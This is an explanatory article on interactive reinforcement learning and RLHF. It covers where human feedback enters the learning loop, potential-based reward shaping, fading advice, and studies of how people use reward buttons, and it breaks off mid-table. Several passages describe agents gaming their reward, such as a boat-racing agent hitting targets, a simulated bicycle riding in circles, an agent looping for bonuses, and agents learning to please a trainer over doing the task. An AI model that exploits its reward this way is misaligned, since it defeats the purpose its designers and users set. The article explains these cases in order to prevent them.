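# Interactive reinforcement learning: how people set an agent's objective, steer its exploration and speed its learning

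## What interactive reinforcement learning is and where RLHF belongs

Interactive reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning in which a person's input during training affects what or how an agent learns. The agent, a computer program or a robot, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score and gradually comes to favour the actions that score higher. In the interactive version, a person might press a button to approve of what a robot has just done, tell it which way to turn, drive it through the task once, or pick the better of two answers from a chatbot. The chatbot case is the best known. Developers train language models such as those behind ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements define what the model should aim for.

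People can also help an agent that already has an objective, by steering it towards actions worth trying or by speeding up its learning. An observer may struggle to tell this help from setting the objective, since the person may press the same button in both cases. The difference is how the agent's learning algorithm uses the signal.

### The learning loop

In a simple example, a small robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. The robot's state is the cell it stands in, and its two actions are left and right. The designer has set a task reward of 1 for reaching the dock, which ends the attempt, and 0 for every other step. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. For example, the policy could be to always go right, or to go right 70% of the time.

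In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) formalize reinforcement learning in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, the reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much a future reward counts now. With γ at 0.9, each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

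The value function V gives the expected sum of discounted future rewards from a state when the agent follows a particular policy. For "always go right", V is 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.729 in cell 1. The function Q gives the same sum when the agent takes a given first action and then follows the policy. Stepping left from cell 3 and then always going right is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729. The action's advantage is Q minus V, here 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171, so stepping left from cell 3 is a small mistake.

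A new robot has none of these numbers and must estimate them. Q-learning, a common method, starts with a guess for every Q value and corrects one of them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the robot was in, a the action it took, r the reward that followed and s′ the state it reached. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is how far the old estimate was off, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the robot corrects at once. Suppose every Q value starts at 0 and α is 0.5. No estimate changes until the robot happens to step right from cell 4 into the dock, which raises Q(4, right) to 0.5. The estimates then improve backwards from the dock, one cell at a time. The next time the robot steps right from cell 3, Q(3, right) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225.

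Until that first success, the robot has no reason to prefer right to left, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose value it does not yet know. A common method is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. With only five cells, the robot soon finds the dock this way. In tasks of practical size, basic methods may need millions of samples, according to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020). This is one reason to bring in a person.

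The other motive is that somebody has to write the reward function. This is trivial for a corridor, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in a busy city, for which the right function is not obvious. Mistakes are easy to make even in games. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a boat-racing agent that should have headed for the finish but learned to hit targets along the track, because hitting them gave more reward.

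Policy-gradient methods don't use Q values. They adjust the policy's probabilities directly, in whichever direction raises the expected reward. Actor-critic methods use both a policy (the actor), which chooses actions, and a value function (the critic), which scores them.

### Where a person can enter the loop

In value-based methods, the reward feeds the value function, which yields a policy, which yields a decision. Najar and Chetouani classify methods for using human advice by which of these four stages the advice enters. To see how much the stage matters in the corridor, suppose a person presses "plus" as the robot steps right out of cell 2.

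If the signal acts as a reward, the program adds it to the task reward, and the learning algorithm treats the sum like any other reward. The plus raises the estimate for going right from cell 2. On later attempts, it also raises the estimate for going right from cell 1, because that step leads to cell 2.

The program can instead treat the plus as a direct rating of that one action. It then uses the plus to update the value function directly, raising Q(2, right) without passing credit back to earlier steps. This in effect sets the discount factor for human signals to zero, a method that Najar and Chetouani find as early as 1994, in work by Dorigo and Colombetti.

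At the policy stage, the plus makes "right" more probable in cell 2 without changing the value estimates. One such method, published by Griffith and colleagues in 2013, uses the record of pluses and minuses to estimate the probability that each action is correct, then multiplies this by the action's probability under the policy learned from reward. If the robot has so far learned from reward to go right with probability 0.6, and the feedback gives a 0.8 probability that right is correct, the product is about 0.86 after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

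A plus comes too late to influence the robot's decision, so the person has to give advice beforehand, such as "go right". The robot follows the advice once. The advice doesn't change any of the robot's stored numbers, and the robot learns only from the reward that follows the step. Najar and Chetouani call this decision biasing and consider it the simplest way to use advice.

A system's designer can use the same kind of signal at different stages. In the literature that Najar and Chetouani tabulate, researchers have fed evaluative feedback (a person's judgement of what the agent has just done) into the reward, the value function and the policy, and have used instructions about the next action at all four stages. The person giving the signal may never learn which stage the designer chose.

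Some algorithms also fit more than one stage. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi use a very similar scheme of four "design dimensions" (reward function, policy, exploration process and value function), but the two surveys classify action biasing differently. This algorithm adds a prediction of the person's feedback to the Q values when the agent chooses an action, without changing the stored Q values. Najar and Chetouani classify it as policy shaping, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi as guided exploration. Both classifications are reasonable, because the sum determines what the agent does, as a policy would, but the prediction no longer influences the choice once its weight has decayed to zero.

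### What the input is for

Kaufmann and colleagues instead divide the field by the role of human interaction, which can define an objective, drive exploration or speed up learning. The stage at which the program inserts the human signal does not determine which of these purposes it serves.

If the dock in the corridor example gives no reward, a person's pluses and minuses are the robot's only score, so they define its objective. If she rewards the robot for staying near cell 3, it should learn to stay there. Suppose instead that the dock does give a reward, and she adds a few points for each step to the right. Her signal still enters through the reward, but it is meant to help the robot learn sooner what it would have learned anyway. Whether it does only that depends on whether her points change which policy is best. She could also give points for entering cells the robot has seldom visited,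 which would steer its exploration, again through the reward.

People can also fill one role at several stages. A person who wants the robot to learn faster may add reward, raise Q values, weight the policy or call out directions. An objective doesn't have to be given as a reward, either. In COACH, an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, human feedback adjusts the policy's parameters directly. The update includes no task reward, so the policy learns only from that feedback.

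Stage and role are not fully independent, though. Pure decision biasing makes no lasting change to the agent, so it cannot define an objective by itself. Najar and Chetouani stress that an agent following such guidance still depends on some evaluation of the actions it has tried. Steering exploration and speeding up learning also overlap, because a robot that someone points towards the dock will reach it sooner and so learn sooner. Kaufmann and colleagues give both as examples of what interaction can do and draw no boundary between them.

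Careless labels can hide the role that human feedback plays. "Reward shaping" usually means adding extra rewards to a task reward. But Arzate Cruz and Igarashi apply the label to a 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues that learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from people's choices between clips of behaviour. In that system, now a standard citation for RLHF, people's choices defined the goal. When an older paper uses the phrase, it helps to check whether the agent had a task reward at all.

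### Kinds of human input

The form of a signal affects what a person can convey. Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstration, which requires the teacher to perform the task, from advice, which does not. Advice given during the task includes guidance about future actions and feedback on past ones.

| Type of input | In the corridor | What the agent can learn from it | What it must still find out |
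|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | "Minus" after a step left | Whether the last action was good or bad | Which action would have been better |
| Corrective feedback | "You should have gone right" | That the last action was wrong, and the right one | What to do in states not yet visited |
| Action advice | "Go right now" | Which action to take next | Whether and why it pays |
| Guidance towards an object or a few actions | Pointing at the dock | What is worth trying | Which of the options is best |
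| General instruction | "If you see the dock's light, move towards it" | What to do whenever a condition holds | Cases that the rule does not cover |
| Demonstration | Driving the robot to the dock | A whole sequence of states and actions | The aim behind it, and what to do off that path |
| Preference comparison | Choosing the better of two recorded runs | Which behaviour is better | How much better, and which step made it so |

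Najar and Chetouani arrange most of these by how much control the teacher has. At one end, the agent learns alone from its reward function. Evaluative feedback comes next, since the agent still has to find the right action by trial and error before anyone can praise it. Corrections, guidance and instructions give the teacher progressively more control, and in a demonstration the teacher controls the robot directly.

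Teaching methods that give people more control over the agent also take more effort. Buttons for positive and negative feedback are easy to build and use. For corrections and instructions, a designer must map each signal to an action. To write rules, a teacher must understand the task and the robot's sensors and foresee the situations that matter. Demonstrations require steady attention and the ability to do the task, which is why Najar and Chetouani think instructions are better suited to people with limited physical autonomy. Demonstrations work better in fast-moving tasks, because instructions take time to give.

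Najar and Chetouani treat preference comparisons as a form of evaluative feedback, so these have no separate place on this scale. Comparisons are attractive because the judge need not be good at the task. Kaufmann and colleagues make this argument for interactive feedback in general. They add that agents learning from demonstrations have difficulty outperforming the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

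### RLHF, and the wider terms around it

Kaufmann and colleagues write that RLHF "can be considered a sub-field of interactive RL". In RLHF, people in the loop define the agent's objective and keep refining it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer fixes it in advance. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term for any approach in which human feedback defines the objective, whether the feedback consists of comparisons, scores, corrections, action advice, natural language or implicit signals. They don't limit it to language models, and the 2025 journal version of their paper covers control and robotics most fully, where many of the basic techniques began.

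To decide which works to survey, they use four narrower criteria, and these make a fair portrait of a typical RLHF system:

- The system trains a reward model, a function that predicts how good people would judge a behaviour to be, and then trains the policy on that model's predictions.
- Human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. This excludes reward shaping and any other help towards a goal that somebody has already set.
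- People give feedback interactively and online. Pure imitation of recorded demonstrations therefore falls outside.
- The agent does not wait for the person. It goes on practising against the reward model while nobody is watching, so people need to label only some of what it does.

A system can fail one of these tests and still be RLHF under the paper's broad definition. That definition includes methods that optimise a policy on human feedback without a reward model, which have gained new interest in the fine-tuning of language models. The requirement of online feedback is also hard to apply to language models. If a developer gathers one batch of comparisons, trains on it and stops, people have defined the objective, but through only a single exchange. It seems reasonable to keep such systems in the field, because collecting the comparisons is itself a stage of the training, though a reader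 who takes "interactive" strictly could object.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi draw the outer boundary differently. They call an approach interactive when a person tailors some element of the underlying algorithm, either to improve its performance or to get a suitable policy. This definition covers a good deal of programming. For example, they include an experiment in which participants wrote code specifying which states of a simulated football game the agent should treat as similar, without having to react to anything the agent did. The code sped up learning in the football game, but the same exercise in Super Mario made performance worse.

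"Human-in-the-loop" is a broader term still. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff et al., 2024) holds that all reinforcement learning is fundamentally human-in-the-loop, even when the finished agent works alone, and places human involvement in development, learning, evaluation and deployment. On that view, a person who tests a finished agent is in the loop even if she has taught it nothing. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) likewise groups explainable policies and shared human-machine control with learning from feedback and demonstration. These broad categories suit research on trust and usability, but they are less useful for working out how a given human signal affects an agent's goal.

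### From the advice taker to Cobot

The idea of teaching a machine as one teaches a person is as old as artificial intelligence. Najar and Chetouani begin with Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 giving a machine good sense organs, teaching it English and then following "the normal teaching of a child". In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a system that could learn by being told. Hayes-Roth and colleagues produced the first working program of that sort in 1981, writing concepts, rules and heuristics for a card-playing agent in the programming language LISP. By 1992 Clouse and Utgoff had combined advice with reinforcement learning by rewarding an agent for the actions that a teacher proposed.

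The teacher in these systems was usually an expert, but in *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues used a crowd. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users chatted and acted through typed commands. It spent most of its time in a busy public room, and every few minutes it picked one of nine actions: staying silent, changing the subject (in one of four ways), starting a "roll call", a word game popular there (in one of two ways), remarking on the mood of the room, or introducing two users to each other. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Cobot also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as feedback, but gave them less weight.

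Cobot had no task reward. Its objective was to do what users liked, and they liked different things, so the designers kept a separate value function for each user and had Cobot act on a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. This prevented any one enthusiastic user from dominating Cobot's behavior and kept each learning problem small, which mattered because feedback was scarce. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions.

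Of those users, 218 gave Cobot feedback 20 times or fewer, and for the vast majority the learned policy stayed close to random choice. Cobot learned more from a few dedicated users. One gave feedback 594 times, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for that user with probability 0.99. When that user entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted visibly towards roll calls. Another user gave feedback only 69 times, and the probability of a social remark rose to 0.38, compared with 0.11 for random choice.

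Average reward fell over the five months, which would usually mean that the experiment had failed. Isbell and colleagues argue that average reward was the wrong measure, because tastes in LambdaMOO drifted, users tired of what had once amused them, and satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Both dedicated trainers gave less feedback over time, although Cobot had by then learned what they wanted. The evidence for this explanation is good for those two users but weak for the rest, and Isbell and colleagues concede that nobody could repeat an experiment in a living online community. Still, the problem is general, because when people's reactions are the only statement of the goal, a drop in praise may mean that the agent is doing worse, that its teachers are satisfied, or that they are bored.

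The field got its name a few years later. In a 2005 workshop paper, *Real-time Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Robots*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal proposed "Interactive Reinforcement Learning" as a way to train assistive robots through natural interaction. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi credit the paper with formally introducing the term. RLHF is more recent. Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to 2011 work on learning from preferences, and its name to publications on language models from 2021 and 2022. Under their broad definition, Cobot counts as RLHF because its users' feedback defined its objective. But it had no separate reward model, so it falls outside the narrower group of systems that their survey covers.

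## How to tell setting a goal from helping to reach it

It is harder to tell whether a person is setting the goal or helping to reach it when the agent, unlike Cobot, already has a task reward and the person adds her own signals to it. She may believe that she is helping while her signals change what the agent learns to aim for.

One way to tell is to ask whether, if the agent could go on learning forever, different input from the person would change which policy is best by the measure that the learning algorithm optimises. If so, her input sets at least part of the objective. Otherwise, she can affect only the route the agent takes or how fast it learns. The measure being optimised may not match what she wants.

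In the corridor, a person who calls out directions is only helping. If she called "go left" instead of "go right", the robot would waste time, but as long as it kept exploring, it would still learn that only the dock gives a reward. If she instead takes away points whenever the motor whines, she sets part of the objective, and the best policy may then be to reach the dock quietly. In RLHF, people's judgements usually replace the task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it then makes no sense to ask whether the original task's best policy is still best, unless somebody has explicitly tied the new reward to the old one.

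The test depends on what different input could do, because a sensible trainer may happen to add points that leave the best policy unchanged, while another trainer with the same button could change it. The trainer's intentions do not affect the result. In *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) describe reward shaping as modifying the reward function to improve learning without altering the optimal policy. By that definition, someone who adds points to help but accidentally changes the best policy has not done reward shaping. The term is also used more loosely for any extra reward on top of a task reward, whether or not it changes the best policy.

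The distinction is less clear in practice because no agent learns forever. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3 and cell 1 holds a second dock, as good as the one in cell 5. Both directions are optimal, so a person who points right decides which solution the robot finds without changing what counts as best. If the dock in cell 1 gave twice the reward, a robot that the person steered to cell 5 on every attempt would finish training with the worse solution. It therefore helps to separate what an ideal learner would end up with from what this learner had found when training stopped.

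### How a bonus can change the goal

An agent moves between two places, A and B. From A it can only step to B. From B it can step back to A or to a goal, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the attempt. No other step gives a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that starts at A and heads for the goal reaches it on its second step, so its discounted reward is 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. An agent that walks back and forth forever gets 0.

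A trainer wants to encourage progress, so she adds a reward of 1 whenever the agent steps from A to B. Going to the goal is now worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. But an agent that turns back at B can collect the bonus again every two steps, discounted each time by a further 0.9² = 0.81. The loop is therefore worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the best policy is now to repeat it forever and never reach the goal. More training won't help, because an agent with more accurate estimates will choose the loop more reliably.

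Any bonus below about 0.84 would have left the goal as the better choice. But if γ were 0.99, a bonus of just over 0.08 would be enough to keep the agent looping. To pick a safe bonus, the trainer would need to know the discount factor, the value of the goal and the length of every loop the agent might find.

Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The standard example is an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle where it was heading towards the goal.

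### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add reward without this risk. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a guess at how promising the state is. Each step from s to s′ then earns an added reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential works like height on a map. The agent earns points for climbing and pays them back when it comes down. To see why this leaves the best policy alone, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each one as usual:

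[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After T steps, this telescoping sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

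The argument also works from any later state and after any first action. If Q′ is the value with the added rewards and Q the value without them, then

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state cannot change which action is best. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) notes that the same subtraction applies to the action values of every policy, not only the best one. So a policy that falls slightly short of the best with the added rewards falls short by the same amount without them.

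In the example, let Φ(B) be 1 and let Φ be 0 at A and at the goal. The reward is now 0.9 for the step from A to B and −1 for the step back. With discounting, the total for a round trip is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The step from B into the goal is also reduced by 1, so its reward is 3 instead of 4. Reaching the goal from A is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6, the same as before anyone helped.

| Added reward | Value of looping, from A | Value of going to the goal, from A |
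|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.6 |
| 1 for each step from A to B | 5.26 | 4.6 |
| 1 for every step | 10 | 5.5 |
| Potential of 1 at B, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 3.6 |

Some potentials help more than others. According to Klassen, an ideal choice would be the value function of the best policy. In the corridor, this means potentials of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 1 to 4, and 0 at the dock. Every step right then gives a total reward of zero, while a step left from cell 3 immediately gives −0.171, which is its advantage. The robot therefore no longer has to look more than one step ahead.

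Designers don't know the true value function before training, so they guess it. Ng and his co-authors used a grid in which each step gave a reward of −1 and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated a state's value as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows precisely why a wrong guess does limited damage. A Q-learning agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same corrections as one that receives none but whose Q values start higher by Φ(s). For example, if the learning rate is 0.5 and the shaped agent's Q values start at 0, its first step from A to B raises its estimate by 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. An agent without added rewards, whose Q values at B start at 1, makes the same change because its update counts 0.9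 × 1 from the next state. Both agents also choose actions the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between Q values in a state, as they do with most common exploration methods.

A fixed potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct, though this may take a long time. Wiewiora warns that when starting values are below the true ones, the time needed to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. So although the potential doesn't change what the agent should eventually learn, a trainer can still choose one that makes learning impractically slow.

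### Conditions, and tasks that end

The derivation relied on the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappearing. In a task that ends, the term remains, and it depends on where and when the agent stops. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives the example of an agent choosing between two exits. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.9 and a potential of 0 where the agent stands, the shaped reward is 109 for the first exit and 900 for the second, so the agent wrongly picks the second.

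The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, including at a time limit. If a designer stops every attempt after 200 steps, the state the agent is in at that point needs a potential of zero for that attempt, although it can keep its usual potential in others. Grześ first suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but later found that this only moves the problem back by one step, because the potentials of the states just before the end can mislead the agent in the same way.

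Other conditions are easier to meet. The shaping formula must use the same γ as the agent. If γ is 1, meaning later rewards count in full, every policy must eventually reach an end state, and that state's potential must be zero.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or multiplying them all by a positive number may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the task. This means that no other form of shaping is safe for all transition probabilities. It doesn't mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, though Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes read it that way. A bonus of 0.5 for each step from A to B is not potential-based, yet it does no harm in the example above. The trainer can't know this without working through the task.

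### Why praise rarely fits the formula

To give potential-based feedback, the trainer in the example would have to award 0.9 for the step from A to B and take away 1 both for the step back and for reaching the goal. Few people would punish success, and many would not punish a step back either, especially if they saw their job as encouragement. A trainer who praises every step does even more damage than one who praises only progress. If each step earns 1, the loop is worth 10 and the goal only 5.5, because the praise stops when the agent reaches the goal.

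Human praise may also depend on things that a potential function over states doesn't capture. A trainer may praise a step because the agent got it wrong last time, then stop once the agent gets it right every time, much as Cobot's dedicated users stopped giving feedback.

It is therefore safer to assume that adding human feedback to the reward can change the objective. A designer can at least watch for this change by training the agent on the sum of the feedback and the task reward but measuring its performance on the task reward alone. If the sum rises while the task reward falls, the agent has probably learned behavior that pleases the trainer but doesn't accomplish the task.

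### Converting advice into potentials

A more ambitious solution is to let people give whatever feedback comes naturally and have the program convert it into potentials. This is hard even for simple advice about actions. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe an expert who tries to encourage the same action in two states by giving it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and there is no discounting, the added reward is 1 − 1, or zero, so her advice cancels out.

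Her potential depends on the action as well as the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced such potentials in 2003, with an added reward of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The rewards still telescope, but the amount subtracted from each action's value, Φ(s, a), now depends on the action, which can change which action looks best. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its Q values before choosing an action.

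Potentials can also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the sum still telescopes if the program uses the same potential when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves. Agents that store old steps and learn from them repeatedly can easily break this rule. Bahrpeyma explains that the terms no longer cancel if a program recalculates a stored step's arrival potential but keeps the old departure potential. Recalculating both with the current potential avoids the mismatch, but the agent then faces a slightly different problem each time the potential changes.

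Harutyunyan and colleagues combined these two ideas. Let H(s, a) be the reward that the adviser would like to give. The program trains a second value function, Φ, on the advice with its sign reversed. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = H(s, a), so the potential-based reward equals the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ started at zero, the agent would not need to add anything back when choosing actions, and the advice would not change the best policy.

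They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice that rewarded every move right or down. An agent that added this advice directly to its reward got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had found a loop of moves that earned net positive reward. The agent with converted advice reached the goal and learned faster than one without advice.

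One reason to doubt this result is that if the added reward ends up equal to the advice, the agent maximises the task reward plus the advice, which is what caused the naive agent's problems. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the mistake. For a decision at time t, the telescoping sum leaves the current potential Φₜ(s, a), not the initial one. Starting Φ at zero therefore protects only the agent's first decision. After that, the agent compares actions whose values have shifted by different amounts.

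The original experiments had used only good advice, so the flaw hadn't shown up. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a four-cell grid, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the adviser rewarded moves away from it. An agent without advice learned the best route, but an agent with converted advice never did, even when they made it explore more at the start. When they corrected the method by adding the current potential back at each decision, the agent found the best route despite the bad advice.

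The corrected method guarantees the right policy, but even with a good adviser the agent learned more slowly than one that received no advice. Because Φ is learned from the reversed advice, praise makes it increasingly negative. The potential that the agent adds back is then more negative than the ones that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the actions that the adviser recommends.

### Fading the human input

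Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ from the advice separately. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign undoes the reversal of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of attempts, after which the agent decides by Q alone. In the tests, an agent using PIES found the best route in the small grid even with the bad adviser. PIES also sped up learning when the advice was good, though only slightly in that grid.

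The experimenters chose the length of the fade to suit the advice. In the four-cell grid, the fade lasted 5 attempts for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the length this way. A fade that is too long leaves the agent less time to recover from bad advice before training stops, though it doesn't change what the agent would eventually learn.

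A simpler remedy is to keep adding the trainer's points to the reward but multiply them by a weight that falls to zero. Here the advice does enter the Q values, and the agent has to unlearn it. Suppose the looping agent has accurate estimates when the trainer stops giving her bonus. At B, it values turning back at 4.74 and going to the goal at 4, so it goes round the loop once more. With a learning rate of 1, this trip lowers its estimate for turning back to 3.84, and the next time it reaches B it goes to the goal.

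The agent recovers only because it has tried the goal before. If it hadn't, its estimate for the goal might still be 0, while the estimates for the loop would keep shrinking but never reach 0. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would then circle forever without reward, so fading has to be combined with continued exploration.

It also assumes that the trainer was only meant to help. If she was taking away points for a whining motor because the designer had forgotten about noise, fading out her input removes the only part of the reward that penalized noise.

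### Changing only what the agent tries

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and let the person influence only which actions the agent tries. Bahrpeyma classifies such guidance separately from reward shaping, and the potential-based theorem does not apply to it. Whether the guidance changes the goal depends on how the agent learns.

Each time Q-learning corrects an estimate, it uses the value of the best next action, max Q(s′, a′), even if the agent then does something else. Researchers therefore call it off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. The correction is the same whether the person or the agent chose the last action, and whichever of them will choose the next. The person affects which estimates the agent corrects and how often, but not the values they finally settle on.

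Sarsa, a closely related method that Najar and Chetouani describe alongside Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent takes next. It therefore learns how good the agent's current behaviour is, including whatever a person makes it do. For example, if A also had an exit that paid 3.3, heading for the goal would still be better, at 3.6. If a person then sent the agent back from B half the time, Q-learning would still value the step to B at 3.6. Sarsa would include the interruptions and value the step at about 3.14, so the agent would favour the exit. Once the person stopped interfering, Sarsa could correct this value, but only if the agent went to B again. PIES used Sarsa in these experiments, which is one reason why the agent needs time to learn after the advice has faded.

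Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, with a learning rate that decreases at a suitable pace. No agent can literally do this, but the requirement shows what kind of guidance causes trouble. If the person sends the agent back from B every time, it never learns the reward at the goal, and its estimate stays at its initial value. Her guidance then determines the outcome, just as changing the reward would. Something similar can happen when a person takes over the controls so often that the agent rarely faces the consequences of its own choices.

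The proof also assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. A neural network instead generalises from the actions the agent has tried to those it hasn't, so a person who steers the agent through one part of an environment can also shift its estimates for the rest. In a small task with a table of Q values, an easy safeguard is to let the agent ignore the person some of the time. If it follows her advice on nine steps out of ten and picks a random action on the tenth, it can still discover that she was wrong.

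## What people mean by the signals they give

The examples so far have treated a plus as a number to add to the reward or as a vote for the action just taken. But someone who presses "plus" may be praising the last step, asking for the next one or encouraging an agent that seems to be struggling. If the program misinterprets the signal, it will learn something the person didn't mean to teach. Researchers have therefore studied how people use a reward button when they train an agent.

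### Rewards for things the agent has not done yet

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The game, later known as Sophie's Kitchen, has a shelf, a table, an oven and five objects: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The robot has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt.

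Participants could communicate with the agent only by dragging the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1. If they clicked on an object to do so, the reward was supposed to be about that object. The instructions described both general and object-specific rewards as feedback. The program ignored the object and used every reward in the same way, as ordinary Q-learning would.

Many people nevertheless used the object rewards to tell the robot what to do next. The clearest evidence is the rewards they gave to the bowl or tray while it stood empty on the shelf. No sensible way of baking the cake involves putting either one back empty, so a reward at that point can only mean "pick this up". Of the 18 participants, 15 gave such rewards, and for more than half, these made up a substantial share of all their bowl and tray rewards.

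Q-learning credits a reward to the last action, even when the teacher means it as a request for the next one. Suppose the robot has just put the spoon back on the shelf, and the teacher rewards the bowl to say "take this next". With the study's learning rate of 0.3, a reward of 1 raises an untrained robot's estimate of the value of putting the spoon back by about 0.3, and picking up the bowl becomes no more likely. Several participants noticed that object rewards "did not seem to be working", and many stopped using them.

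Most people also gave more positive than negative rewards, even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest people may have felt a need to encourage it. Or they may have stopped punishing it because it showed no immediate reaction. Either way, a designer can't assume an average amount of praise means average behaviour.

Thomaz and Breazeal then let teachers guide the robot separately from rewarding it. A right-click put a yellow square around an object, and the robot chose at random among the actions involving that object. The click affected only the robot's next choice, while rewards continued to update the Q values. They also had the robot look at the objects it was considering, so that teachers could see when it was unsure, and made it respond to punishment by trying to undo its last action. *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning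 in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) reports that these three changes improved performance in a follow-up study published in 2008, in which only one of 13 participants failed to teach the task. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues) notes that people were less inclined to use the reward button to motivate the robot when they had a separate button for doing so.

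### The same step, praised and punished

Even when people judge an agent's last action, their judgement depends on what they have seen it do before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The experimenters told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. Bad dogs walked straight across the green, alright dogs took a detour around it, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

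Each participant watched three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, labeled with punishments such as scolding and a mild electric shock and rewards such as praise and treats. The experimenters had programmed the walks in advance so that the dog behaved as described on the first two, but every dog took the detour on the third. They then compared the three groups' ratings of the first step of the third walk, which was identical for all groups.

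| How the dog had behaved before | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
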